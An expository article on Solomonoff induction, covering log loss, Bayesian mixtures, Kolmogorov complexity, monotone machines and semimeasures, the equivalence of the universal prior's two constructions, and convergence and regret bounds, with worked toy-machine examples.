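# Solomonoff induction as an ideal prior for agents that only predict their observations

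## What it means to predict a sequence of observations

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting the next item in a sequence of observations from the items that came before. It takes every computer program that could have produced the observations so far, gives shorter programs more weight than longer ones, and adds up the weight behind each possible next item. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. No computer can carry it out exactly, but its defenders treat it as the ideal that practical learning methods should approximate. One of them, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, argues in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) that it completes the usual statistical theory of induction. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), doubts that the ideal gives practical methods much guidance.

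On each turn, an agent states a probability that the next bit will be a 1, then sees whether it is a 0 or a 1. The source of the bits is called the environment, and the stream of bits is called the observation sequence. The agent cannot ask questions or choose what to observe, and its stated probabilities do not affect which bits arrive.

Many questions can easily be framed as sequence prediction. Hutter's examples include whether it will rain tomorrow given past weather, which number follows 1, 4, 9, 16, and how likely the sun is to fail to rise tomorrow after 5,000 years of sunrises. Letters, numbers and measurements of finite precision can all be encoded as bits, so in principle, using only two symbols loses no generality.

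Other problems must first be rearranged into a sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, recode classification by listing the known cases, each item followed by its class, and putting the new item at the end. If the task is to diagnose patients from scans, the sequence runs scan, diagnosis, scan, diagnosis, scan, and the next symbol is the answer. Regression, the estimation of a function from examples, works the same way, with function values in place of classes. The agent never writes down a general rule for telling sick patients from healthy ones, though appending any given scan to the sequence yields its diagnosis for that scan. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this because they think only predictions matter for decisions, but someone who wants an explanation may find it a real loss.

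### Predictors, measures and log loss

A predictor is a rule that turns any finite sequence of observations into probabilities for the next one. The rule for a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, whatever the earlier flips were. The rule for a deck of cards in a known order gives probability 1 to a single card, which depends on how many cards have already been drawn.

It is often easier to work with whole sequences. A measure, written μ, assigns a probability to every finite sequence x, namely the probability that the observations begin with x. Two conditions define it. The empty sequence has probability 1, and for every x

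μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x),

where x0 means x followed by a 0. Anything that begins with x must go on with a 0 or a 1, so the probability of x splits between those two continuations. For the fair coin, every sequence of n bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ.

Measures and predictors contain the same information, because each can be computed from the other. Under a measure μ, the probability of a 1 after x is μ(x1)/μ(x). This ratio is undefined when x has probability zero, which matters little here. Multiplying a predictor's successive predictions together gives a measure. An environment that behaves randomly is itself a measure, so a hypothesis about the environment and a way of predicting it are mathematically the same object.

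Predictions are usually scored by log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. If a predictor gives an event probability 0.5, its loss is 1 bit whether or not the event occurs. If it gives probability 0.9, its loss is 0.15 bits when the event occurs and 3.32 bits when it does not. If it gives probability 0 to something that then happens, its loss is infinite. An agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual belief, for example by stating exactly 0.7 when it believes the chance of a 1 is 0.7.

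Log loss also adds up neatly. Take three bits to which a predictor gave, in turn, the probabilities a, b and c. The total loss is −log a − log b − log c, which equals −log(abc). But abc is just the probability that the corresponding measure gives to the three bits together. For any length n the same step gives

total loss = −log μ(x₁) − log μ(x₂ | x₁) − … − log μ(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) = −log μ(x₁…xₙ),

where the bar means "given". So the whole record of a predictor over a million turns comes down to one number, the probability it gave in advance to the sequence that in fact occurred.

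A predictor's regret relative to another is its extra total loss on the same sequence. By the identity above, this is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two predictors gave the sequence. If predictor A gave the sequence an eighth of the probability that predictor B gave it, A's regret relative to B is 3 bits, regardless of the sequence's length.

### A mixture of two coins

The agent usually does not know which measure is the true one. A Bayesian mixture gives each candidate measure a weight and predicts with the weighted average. After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. This shifts weight towards the candidates that predicted well.

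Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads with probability 0.9, and the agent begins by giving the two possibilities equal weight. The tosses come out heads, heads, tails.

| Toss | Weight on the fair coin | Weight on the 0.9 coin | Mixture's probability of heads | Result | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 | heads | 0.515 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 0.643 | 0.757 | heads | 0.401 |
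| 3 | 0.236 | 0.764 | 0.806 | tails | 2.363 |
| next | 0.607 | 0.393 | 0.657 | | |

After the first toss, for instance, the fair coin's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the biased coin's becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Dividing both by their sum, 0.7, gives the second row. Two heads raise the biased coin's weight, but a single tail then lowers it below its starting value, because the biased coin has only a 0.1 probability of landing tails.

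The three losses add up to 3.28 bits. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence is the average of 0.125 (fair coin) and 0.081 (biased coin), which is 0.103, and −log 0.103 is again 3.28. An agent certain of the fair coin would have lost 3 bits and one certain of the biased coin 3.63, so the mixture's regret against the better of the two is 0.28 bits.

The regret could never have exceeded 1 bit, because the mixture gives any sequence at least half the probability that either coin gives it, and halving the probability adds one bit of loss. Sterkenburg shows that the same argument applies to any countable list of hypotheses, where the regret relative to a hypothesis with starting weight w is at most −log w for every sequence of any length. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the agent's total regret relative to the best one is at most 20 bits.

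### The problem of the priors

The equal starting weights in the example were arbitrary. After the same two heads, an agent that started with a weight of 0.99 on the fair coin would give a third head a probability of 0.513, compared with 0.806 in the table. Both agents apply Bayes' rule correctly. Their starting weights are the prior, and Bayes' rule does not specify how to choose it. Hutter calls the probability axioms "mute" on this choice.

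What Sterkenburg calls the establishment view among Bayesians, which he traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, holds that rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and updating in line with the evidence, but places no constraint on where a person begins. On this view, the prior expresses assumptions about the world that suit some circumstances and not others. With enough data, the effect of the starting weights often disappears, provided none of them is zero, since a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. But an agent also has to make predictions before it has that much data, and the prior can affect those greatly.

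An old remedy is to treat all hypotheses alike when nothing favours one over another. This works well enough with two coins, but in other cases it is unclear what to treat alike. Rathmanner and Hutter consider 1,000 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls. One could give equal weight to every possible number of black draws, from 0 to 1,000, or to every possible sequence of draws, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The two choices lead to very different predictions, though both seem to express the same ignorance. After ten black balls in a row, equal weight on the numbers puts the chance of another black ball at 11/12. Equal weight on the sequences keeps it at 1/2, even after 900 black balls, so an agent with that prior never learns from the draws.

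Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have equal weight, because any fixed positive weight would add up to infinity. Solomonoff proposed using computer programs as the hypotheses and giving longer programs less weight. Making this precise requires a standard machine to run the programs on.

### Programs and their length

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is a simple idealised computer. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules determine what to write, where to move and when to stop, based on the symbol under the head and the machine's current state. Nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that a person could follow but a Turing machine could not. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that no such procedure exists.

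Some Turing machines, called universal, can simulate every other Turing machine. A universal machine U reads a description of another machine followed by that machine's input, and produces the same output that machine would. An ordinary computer running an interpreter for a programming language does much the same, except that its memory is limited. A program for U is a finite string of bits, and its length is the number of bits. U can run a program written for another machine if the right translating prefix is added to the front, and this prefix has the same length for every program written for that machine.

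The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U output x:

K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }.

Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of a thousand 9s with a thousand random digits. A program can print the 9s with a short loop. The random digits have no pattern, so a program that prints them has to contain them more or less in full, which takes about 3,300 bits. The phrase "a thousand random digits" is short, but it does not count as a description of the string because it fits a vast number of strings.

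Most strings are patternless. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Strings that are simple in this sense are rare, so a prior that favours them builds in a strong assumption about what the world is like.

K measures only program length, so a ten-line program that needs a billion years to finish counts as simpler than a twenty-line program that finishes at once. K also depends on the choice of universal machine U, though Hutter notes that changing U shifts K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x.

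### Predicting and acting

People usually want predictions to help them make decisions, and for many decisions an agent that only states probabilities is enough. In an example from Rathmanner and Hutter, a patient has a 10% chance of cancer given a test result. Missing a cancer has a loss of 1, and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 0.01. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 with treatment and 0.1 without it, so the doctor should treat even though the patient is probably healthy. A predictor is enough here because the doctor supplies the losses and the choice of treatment cannot change whether the patient had cancer when the test was done.

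The problem changes when the agent's choices affect its later observations. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, pictures the prediction problem as a wall with a narrow slit through which observations reach the agent. Hutter's 2000 extension of the problem adds a second slit through which the agent sends out actions. The environment's next output may now depend on what the agent did, and the agent needs a goal beyond accuracy to choose between actions. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent for this setting, holds a universal prior over environments that respond to its actions and updates that prior on its observations, which include a numerical reward. On each turn, it finds the course of action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon and takes the first step.

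In both settings, the environment can affect the agent only through what the agent observes, and the agent's computations take place outside the world it is predicting.

### Early history

Solomonoff first described his results at a conference at Caltech in 1960, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*, and published them in two parts in March and June 1964. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) proposed four models of prediction. One of them bases a sequence's prior probability on the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine produce it. The paper contained few rigorous results, and Solomonoff thought it likely, though not certain, that the first model was equivalent to the other three.

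The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov independently reached the same notion of complexity and published it in 1965, as did Gregory Chaitin in 1969. Solomonoff's papers drew little attention until Kolmogorov began citing them in 1968, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. The name "Kolmogorov complexity" had nevertheless become standard.

Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made the prior mathematically rigorous in a 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin and in his 1971 Moscow dissertation. In 1978, Solomonoff proved the main result about its predictions, which is that they converge to the true probabilities whenever the observations come from a computable probability distribution.

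## How the universal prior is built from programs

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly and feeds the results to a computer as its program, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so a short program is far more likely to come up than a long one. The universal prior of a sequence x, written M(x), is the probability that the computer's output begins with x.

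### Monotone machines

An ordinary Turing machine can overwrite what it has written, and its output counts only once it stops. A stream of observations has no last item, so the construction needs a machine that prints its output permanently, one bit at a time, and need not ever stop. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) describes one with three tapes. The machine reads its program from an input tape and prints on an output tape, moving in only one direction on each, and it cannot change a symbol once it has printed it. On a separate work tape it can move both ways and erase freely. The machine is called "monotone" because reading more input can lengthen the output but never alter what is already there.

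A universal monotone machine U imitates any of the other monotone machines, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, when its input begins with that machine's code word. U has to find where the code word stops, so no code word may be the beginning of another. Levin's 1971 dissertation, *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory*, used a simple code that writes every bit twice and then adds 01, so 10 becomes 110001. U can find the end of a code word by reading the bits in pairs until it reaches a pair whose bits differ.

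The formula for the universal prior is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over all minimal programs p that make U print something beginning with x. A program is minimal for x if it makes U print x, possibly with more after it, and no shorter beginning of the program already does so.

The sum includes only minimal programs because otherwise it would count the same coin tosses repeatedly. Suppose the input 0 makes the machine print 0s forever without reading further. Then the inputs 00 and 01 also produce 0s, as do all four three-bit inputs that start with 0. The inputs of each length have a combined weight of 1/2, so the sum over all lengths is infinite. All these inputs correspond to a single event, the first toss coming up tails, which the sum over minimal programs counts once.

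No minimal program for x is a prefix of another, so a run of coin tosses can start with at most one of them. Because these events are mutually exclusive, their probabilities sum to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality. The probabilities of all output sequences of a given length also sum to at most 1, because one run of tosses cannot produce two different outputs of the same length.

### A toy machine

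The table below illustrates the sum with a very small machine. The machine can do only four things, so it is not universal, and M here stands for its output probabilities. Each column shows how much each program contributes to the probability of one sequence.

| Input | Output | M(0) | M(00) | M(01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0000… | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0101… | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 110 | one 0, then nothing | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
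| 111, then further bits | a copy of the further bits | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/32 |
| Total | | 15/16 | 17/32 | 9/32 |

The input 111 prints nothing by itself. It takes a fourth bit to print a 0, so the minimal program is 1110, with probability 1/16. Printing 00 takes 11100, with probability 1/32. The sequence 1 has only one minimal program, 1111, so M(1) = 1/16, and M(0) and M(1) add up to 1.

One step later the sums no longer match. M(00) and M(01) add up to 26/32, but M(0) is 30/32. The missing 4/32, or 1/8, is the probability of the program 110, which prints a single 0 and then stalls.

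The toy machine is also not universal. Only its copying program can print a run of n 1s, so the run's probability is 2^(−n−3), which halves with each additional 1. On a universal machine, some fixed program prints 1s forever, so the probability of n 1s stays above a fixed positive number no matter how large n is.

### Semimeasures and normalisation

A measure splits the probability of x exactly between x0 and x1. M does not, because some programs stop printing. It is a semimeasure, which satisfies only the weaker conditions

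ν(empty sequence) ≤ 1 and ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x).

Choosing a better universal machine would not cure this. Wood and colleagues show that every universal machine loses some probability after every sequence. Take a program p whose output begins with x, and let n be the length of x. Put in front of p a fixed instruction and a code for the number n, so that the machine runs p until it has printed n bits and then halts. The new program prints x and nothing more. It is longer than p by a constant and by K(n), taking K here in the version where no program is the beginning of another. Doing this to every program for x gives

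[M(x) − M(x0) − M(x1)] / M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(n)),

where c is a positive constant that depends only on the machine. Since K(n) is at most about log n + 2 log log n, the share that M loses after n bits is at least a constant times 1/(n (log n)²).

The lost probability affects predictions. On the toy machine, the probability of a 1 after a 0 is M(01)/M(0) = 9/30, or 0.30, and the probability of another 0 is 17/30. The remaining 4/30 is assigned to neither. Solomonoff described a remedy called normalisation, which divides by M(00) + M(01) instead of M(0). This raises the probability of a 1 to 9/26, or about 0.35, and the probability of a 0 to 17/26. In this case, the result is the same as removing the stalled program.

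Multiplying the rescaled predictions along a sequence gives a proper measure. On the toy machine, the probability of 01 rises from 0.281 to 15/16 × 9/26, or about 0.325. Rescaling never lowers a sequence's probability, because the divisor at each step is no larger than the original divisor.

Normalisation makes M harder to approximate. M is lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approach it from below, although none can compute it exactly. The program runs every input of up to t bits for t steps, adds up the weights of the minimal inputs whose output so far begins with x, and repeats this with larger and larger t. Because the machine never erases its output, the estimates never fall, and they rise towards M(x). The normalised prediction divides one rising estimate by another. Sterkenburg points out, citing work by Jan Leike and Hutter, that the normalised measure is only limit-computable,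 which means that its estimates eventually settle but can move up or down before then. He asks why someone content with that would not simply average over all limit-computable measures.

Some authors interpret the lost probability as the chance that the observations will end. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity, and the reason comes from a different way of constructing the prior.

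### Levin's wider class of hypotheses

M can also be written as a Bayesian mixture, like the earlier average of a fair coin and a biased coin, but over far more hypotheses. In the toy machine, programs grouped by their opening bits act as the hypotheses. The input 0 gives probability 1 to 0000… and has weight 1/2. The input 10 gives probability 1 to 0101… and has weight 1/4. The stalling program gives probability 1 to a single 0 with nothing after it, and has weight 1/8. The inputs that start with 111 together act as a fair coin with weight 1/8. The weighted average for the sequence 01 is 1/4 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/4, which is again 9/32.

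Constructing a universal mixture directly requires choosing which hypotheses to include. One of Solomonoff's four 1964 models was a mixture over all computable measures, meaning those for which some program can compute the probability of any sequence to any desired accuracy. Hutter writes in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (2006) that this class includes all of today's valid theories of physics.

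No program can list the class of all computable measures. A program that appears to compute a measure may run forever on some sequence, and there is no general test for whether it will, or for whether its probabilities add up correctly. Hutter therefore calls the mixture over this class "completely incomputable".

No computable measure can take the mixture's place. A mixture dominates each of its hypotheses, meaning that it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, gives a short proof that no computable measure dominates all the others. Suppose a computable measure ρ did. None of the sequences 1, 01, 001, 0001 and so on is the beginning of another, so their probabilities under ρ add up to at most 1 and must shrink towards 0. Because ρ is computable, a program can search through them for one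 with probability below 1/2, then a later one with probability below 1/8, and in general a j-th one with probability below 2⁻ʲ/j. Now define a new computable measure that gives the j-th of these sequences probability 2⁻ʲ, which is more than j times what ρ gives it. Since j can be arbitrarily large, no fixed fraction works, and ρ does not dominate the new measure. A diagonal argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam leads to the same conclusion.

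Levin's solution was to admit all lower semicomputable semimeasures. These are exactly the output probabilities of monotone machines running on coin tosses. The procedure for approaching M from below works for any monotone machine, so each machine gives a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Conversely, Levin showed how to build a machine for any such semimeasure. Whenever the estimate for a sequence x goes up, the construction assigns x unused input strings whose total weight equals the increase, and the machine prints x when it reads any of them.

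Listing the hypotheses is now easy, because a program can list all monotone machines. It can include the ones that stall, since they still define semimeasures. Computability theory had already taken a similar approach, because a program can easily list all programs but cannot list exactly those that halt on every input.

The mixture over the wider class is

ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …,

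where ν₁, ν₂, ν₃ and so on are all the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The weights are positive, add up to at most 1, and are themselves lower semicomputable. A program can approach ξ from below by running the estimates for all the weights and hypotheses side by side. So ξ is a lower semicomputable semimeasure too, and it appears somewhere in the list of hypotheses that it averages.

The proof that ruled out ρ does not apply to ξ, because it requires searching for sequences of low probability, and an estimate that can only rise never shows that a probability is low. One reason Levin gives for introducing the wider class is that no computable measure dominates all the others. Sterkenburg suggests treating this as the main reason.

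### Two constructions of the same priors

The universal prior can be built in two ways. One runs random programs on a universal machine, giving M, and the other averages over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, giving ξ. Zvonkin and Levin's 1970 survey included the result that M and ξ agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues later proved the stronger result that the two methods yield exactly the same set of priors, except for a trivial difference on the empty sequence, which has probability 1 under M and slightly less under ξ.

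Getting from a machine to a mixture takes the same sorting of programs as in the toy example. Every program that makes U print anything starts with the code word of some machine Tᵢ. Collecting the programs by code word gives

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of the code word for Tᵢ) · νᵢ(x),

where νᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ, running on coin tosses, prints something beginning with x. This is a mixture, with weights that come from the lengths of the code words. Under Levin's doubling code, the i-th machine has a code word of about 2 log i bits, so its weight is roughly a constant divided by i².

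Conversely, to build a machine from a mixture, we write each weight as a sum of powers of 1/2 and give the hypothesis an n-bit code word for each term 2^-n. A hypothesis with weight 3/8, for instance, gets a code word of two bits and another of three, because 3/8 = 1/4 + 1/8. Since the weights sum to at most 1, we can choose the code words so that none is the beginning of another. The new machine reads a code word and then imitates the machine for that hypothesis, so its output probabilities are those of the mixture.

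In *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, Sterkenburg (2015) noticed and repaired a gap in this half of the original proof. Different machines can have the same output probabilities, so a list of machines that covers every semimeasure may still omit some machines, and the machine built from that list might not be universal. The repair uses any universal machine V. Its output probabilities form a semimeasure, so some machine on the list must have the same probabilities, and V can replace it. The mixture stays the same, and the machine built from the new list can imitate V and, through V, every other machine.

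The equivalence also explains how M can cover random environments even though its formula adds up deterministic programs, each of which prints a fixed sequence. A program can contain the results of random events as part of its text. For example, the toy machine's input 1110110 prints 0110, and all the inputs of this form together behave like a fair coin. Other machines turn fair tosses into biased ones. A machine that reads two bits at a time and prints a 1 only if both are 1s gives each 1 a probability of 1/4.

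Sterkenburg proves that the fair coin supplying the input can be replaced by a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, or by any other computable measure under which no single infinite sequence has positive probability. The universal machines together still give the same set of priors, provided that one leaves out machines with a code word that the new source never produces. Changing the coin usually changes a given machine's prior, but some other machine then gives the original one. With a biased coin, programs of equal length can have different weights, which complicates the claim that the prior expresses Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

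The choice of weights in the mixture is also open. Hutter gives each hypothesis ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), and argues that no other reasonable choice leads to essentially better bounds on the prediction error. Sterkenburg replies that this does not single out any particular prior. The mixture with Hutter's weights is one of the hypotheses, so any other universal mixture assigns it some positive weight w. Replacing it with its components adds w · 2^(−K(ν)) to the weight of every ν without changing any probabilities. So every universal mixture can be written with weights at least as large as Hutter's, up to a constant factor. Hutter's argument is a sound defence of universal mixtures in general, but it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

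Some semimeasures dominate all the others without coming from either construction. Wood and colleagues produce one by taking a dominating semimeasure, setting the probability of each possible first bit to exactly 1/2, and halving the probability of every longer sequence. The first-bit probabilities then sum to 1, which can never happen on a universal machine, but the altered semimeasure still dominates. Solomonoff's convergence theorem requires only dominance, so Wood and colleagues ask whether the additional properties of M help with induction, but leave the question open.

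### All programs and the shortest program

M adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the observations, although people sometimes summarise Solomonoff induction as choosing the shortest one. Km(x) denotes the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. On the toy machine, the shortest program for the sequence 0 is the single bit 0, which has weight 1/2, whereas M(0) is 15/16. An agent that relied on this program alone would be certain that the next bit is 0. It would ignore the program 10, which fits the observation equally well and is only one bit longer.

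On the toy machine, replacing M(x) with 2^(−Km(x)) does not even give a semimeasure. It assigns 1/2 to the sequence 0, 1/2 to 00 and 1/4 to 01, so the two continuations add up to 3/4, more than the 1/2 assigned to the sequence they both continue. This happens because the program 10 counts towards 01 but not towards 0, although it prints both.

On a universal machine, M(x) is at least 2^(−Km(x)), because the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. Sterkenburg notes that M(x) can exceed this bound by more than any fixed factor. Levin proved a limit on the gap for a closely related complexity, the length of the shortest program that returns the i-th bit of x when given i. If this length is k bits, −log M(x) differs from k by at most 2 log k plus a constant. For k = 1,000, the limit is about 20 bits, apart from the constant. This is a small difference in program length but a factor of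 about a million in probability, which can matter because predictions are ratios of such probabilities.

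## How the prior makes predictions and how fast they improve

Solomonoff induction predicts by dividing one value of the universal prior by another. After the observations x, the probability that the next symbol is a is

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x).

In terms of programs, the agent drops every program whose output disagrees with x, then compares the remaining weight behind each possible next symbol.

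On the toy machine, after the agent sees 01, only the alternating program, 10, and the copying program, 111, still fit. The alternating program has weight 1/4, and the copying program adds 1/32 to M(01) and 1/64 to M(010). The probability that the next bit is 0 is therefore M(010)/M(01) = (17/64)/(18/64) = 17/18. The table follows the agent along the sequence 0101….

| Seen so far | Next bit | Probability given to it | Log loss (bits) | Total loss (bits) |
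|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 15/16 | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| 0 | 1 | 9/30 | 1.737 | 1.830 |
| 01 | 0 | 17/18 | 0.082 | 1.913 |
| 010 | 1 | 33/34 | 0.043 | 1.956 |
| 0101 | 0 | 65/66 | 0.022 | 1.978 |

Most of the loss comes on the second bit, because the program that prints only 0s starts with half the total weight. From the second bit on, M gives the first n bits a probability of 1/4 + 2^(−n−3). The total loss therefore approaches −log(1/4), or 2 bits, which is the length of the program 10.

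The agent also becomes confident about the whole future of the sequence. After 0101, the probability that the pattern continues forever is 1/4 divided by 33/128, or 32/33. Many standard priors never allow such confidence. Laplace's rule, which comes from giving every possible bias of a coin equal weight, predicts another 1 with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n 1s in a row. But it gives k more 1s in a row a probability of only (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), which falls to zero as k grows. Hutter objects that scientists come to believe all ravens are black after seeing a tiny fraction of them, and that Laplace's rule cannot account for this.

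### The regret bound

The loss of 2 bits is an instance of the same bound that limited the two-coin mixture's regret to 1 bit. Let ν be any hypothesis in the mixture and w its weight. The derivation takes three lines:

M(x) ≥ w · ν(x)

−log M(x) ≤ −log ν(x) − log w

(total loss of M) − (total loss of ν) ≤ −log w.

The first line is dominance, the second follows by taking the negative logarithm of both sides, and the third restates the result in terms of total log loss.

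With weights of 2^(−K(ν)), the regret is at most K(ν) bits, plus a constant that depends on the machine. If a 100-bit program describes ν, then over a million observations M loses at most 0.0001 bits per observation more than ν does, ignoring the constant. The derivation doesn't use averaging or assume anything about where the sequence comes from, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses every bit.

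On the toy machine, the regret can equal the bound exactly. Suppose the bit after 0101 is another 1, which breaks the pattern. M assigned that bit a probability of 1/66, so the agent loses about 6 bits on it, which brings its total loss to 8 bits. Only the copying program still fits, and from then on the agent loses 1 bit per observation. A predictor that always assigns probability 1/2 would have lost 5 bits on the same five observations. The regret is therefore 3 bits, which is the bound for a hypothesis of weight 1/8, and it stays there.

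If the environment always produces the same sequence and a program of K bits prints it, that program has no loss, so M loses at most K bits in total. Each time M gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, it loses at least 1 bit, so this can happen at most K times. Hutter adds that the amounts by which M's probabilities for the actual bits fall below 1 sum to at most K ln 2. Since this sum is finite, the amounts must shrink to zero over an endless sequence. On the binary digits of π, for instance, M's probability for the correct next digit approaches 1.

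### Solomonoff's convergence theorem

In a random environment, even an agent that knows μ exactly keeps losing bits. The useful question is whether M's probabilities approach those of μ. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 shows that they do whenever μ is a computable measure, and it limits the total error along the way. For sequences of bits it states that

Σ E[ (M(1 | x₁…xₜ₋₁) − μ(1 | x₁…xₜ₋₁))² ] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

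up to a machine-dependent constant. The sum runs over all steps t, and E stands for the average over the sequences that μ produces. The theorem assumes that the predictions themselves do not influence the environment.

The original theorem used the normalised prior. When Solomonoff restated it in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, he credited Péter Gács with extending it to the unnormalised M. The bound for M is larger, because normalising the prior can only raise the minimum share of probability it gives to μ's sequences.

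The proof starts by averaging the regret bound over the sequences that μ produces. If x is the first n observations and w is the weight of μ, this gives

E[ log μ(x) − log M(x) ] ≤ −log w.

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between μ and M, which is the expected extra log loss from predicting with M instead of the true probabilities. Log loss adds up over steps, so the divergence for the whole sequence is the sum of the expected divergences at each step.

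At one step, let p be the true probability of a 1 and q the predicted one. The divergence is

d = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and a standard inequality gives (p − q)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · d. If the coin is fair and the agent predicts heads with probability 0.9, for instance, the squared error is 0.16 and the right side is about 0.26. When M leaves some probability unassigned, its loss is only larger, so the inequality still holds. Adding up both sides over all the steps gives the theorem. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, which extends such bounds to predictors that only approximate the ideal, use the same two steps but count the squared errors on both symbols, which doubles each side.

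Suppose that K(μ) is 100, and ignore the machine's constant. The expected squared errors then add up to at most 0.347 × 100, or about 35. Each error of 0.5 or more adds at least 0.25 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 139, however long the sequence is. For errors of 0.1 or more, the limit is about 3,470.

A limit on the expected number of errors still allows a small chance of very many errors. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, bounded this chance using the squared Hellinger distance, which is the sum of (√q − √p)² over the possible symbols. They showed that the probability of the total distance exceeding ln(1/w) by c or more is at most e^(−c/2). For K(μ) = 100, ln(1/w) is about 69. With the normalised prior, the squared error on a bit never exceeds the squared Hellinger distance, so the chance of 318 or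 more errors of at least 0.5 is below 0.7%.

No other predictor could do much better across all environments. Hutter notes that, for most environments, a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable. For example, suppose that one environment is picked uniformly at random from the 2¹⁰⁰ that each print a different string of 100 bits and then 0s forever. Its first 100 bits are equivalent to fair coin tosses, so any predictor has an expected squared error of at least 0.25 on each. The expected total is therefore at least 25, and most of these environments have a complexity of a little over 100 bits.

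The theorem also covers decisions. Suppose each step brings a loss between 0 and 1, depending on the agent's choice and the next observation, and the agent always makes the choice with the lowest expected loss under M. Let L_M be this agent's expected total loss, and L_μ that of an agent who knows μ. Hutter proves that √L_M − √L_μ is at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is about 11.8 for K(μ) = 100. If L_μ is 10,000, then L_M is at most about 12,500. If L_μ is 1,000,000, then L_M is at most about 1,024,000, or 2.4% more.

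### What the bounds leave open

A limit on the total error does not determine when the errors will occur. A series with a finite sum can still contain occasional terms larger than 1/n, so Solomonoff's inference that errors on individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n is too strong.

An example from Hutter shows such terms in a very simple environment. Suppose the agent has seen n 1s in a row, one for each sunrise so far. A program that prints n 1s and then a 0 has to specify n, which takes about K(n) bits, while a fixed program prints 1s forever. The result is that

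M(0 | n ones) ≈ 2^(−K(n)),

up to a constant factor. For most n this is at most about 1/n, much as under Laplace's rule. But some numbers have unusually short descriptions. An ordinary seven-digit number takes about 20 bits or more to specify, whereas 2²⁰ takes hardly more than the number 20 does. After 2²⁰ sunrises, then, the agent gives the end of the world a noticeably higher probability than it did a few days earlier.

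Hutter finds this odd but not absurd. People expected software failures on 1 January 2000, and solar eclipses fall on special dates. An agent who did not know when the sequence began would average over possible starting points, which would smooth out the peaks. The peaks cannot be both high and frequent, because these probabilities have a finite sum. But enormous numbers such as 2^(2^100) have short descriptions, so a peak can still occur after any practical amount of data.

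Hutter also gives a bound on the errors still to come. After the observations x₁…xₙ, the expected remaining error, measured by Hellinger distance, is at most about

(K(μ | x₁…xₙ) + K(n)) · ln 2,

where K(μ | x₁…xₙ) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ when it has the observations as extra input. He imagines an environment that shows the same picture again and again, where the picture takes a million bits to describe. The bound on the total error is then close to a million, which is useless in practice. Once the agent has seen the picture, a short program can turn that observation into a description of the whole environment, so only a handful of errors remain. The agent does not know μ, however, and cannot calculate either bound for its own situation.

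Convergence also holds only with probability 1 under μ. A fair coin could land heads forever, although this has probability zero. M's predicted probability of heads would then approach 1 while the true probability stayed at 1/2.

A further question is whether M at least converges on every sequence that looks typical of μ. Per Martin-Löf gave the standard definition of a typical, or random, sequence, and Levin restated it in an equivalent form using M. A sequence is random for μ if M's total log loss never falls more than some fixed number of bits below μ's. An endless run of heads is not random for a fair coin, because the coin hypothesis loses 1 bit per toss while M's total loss stays finite.

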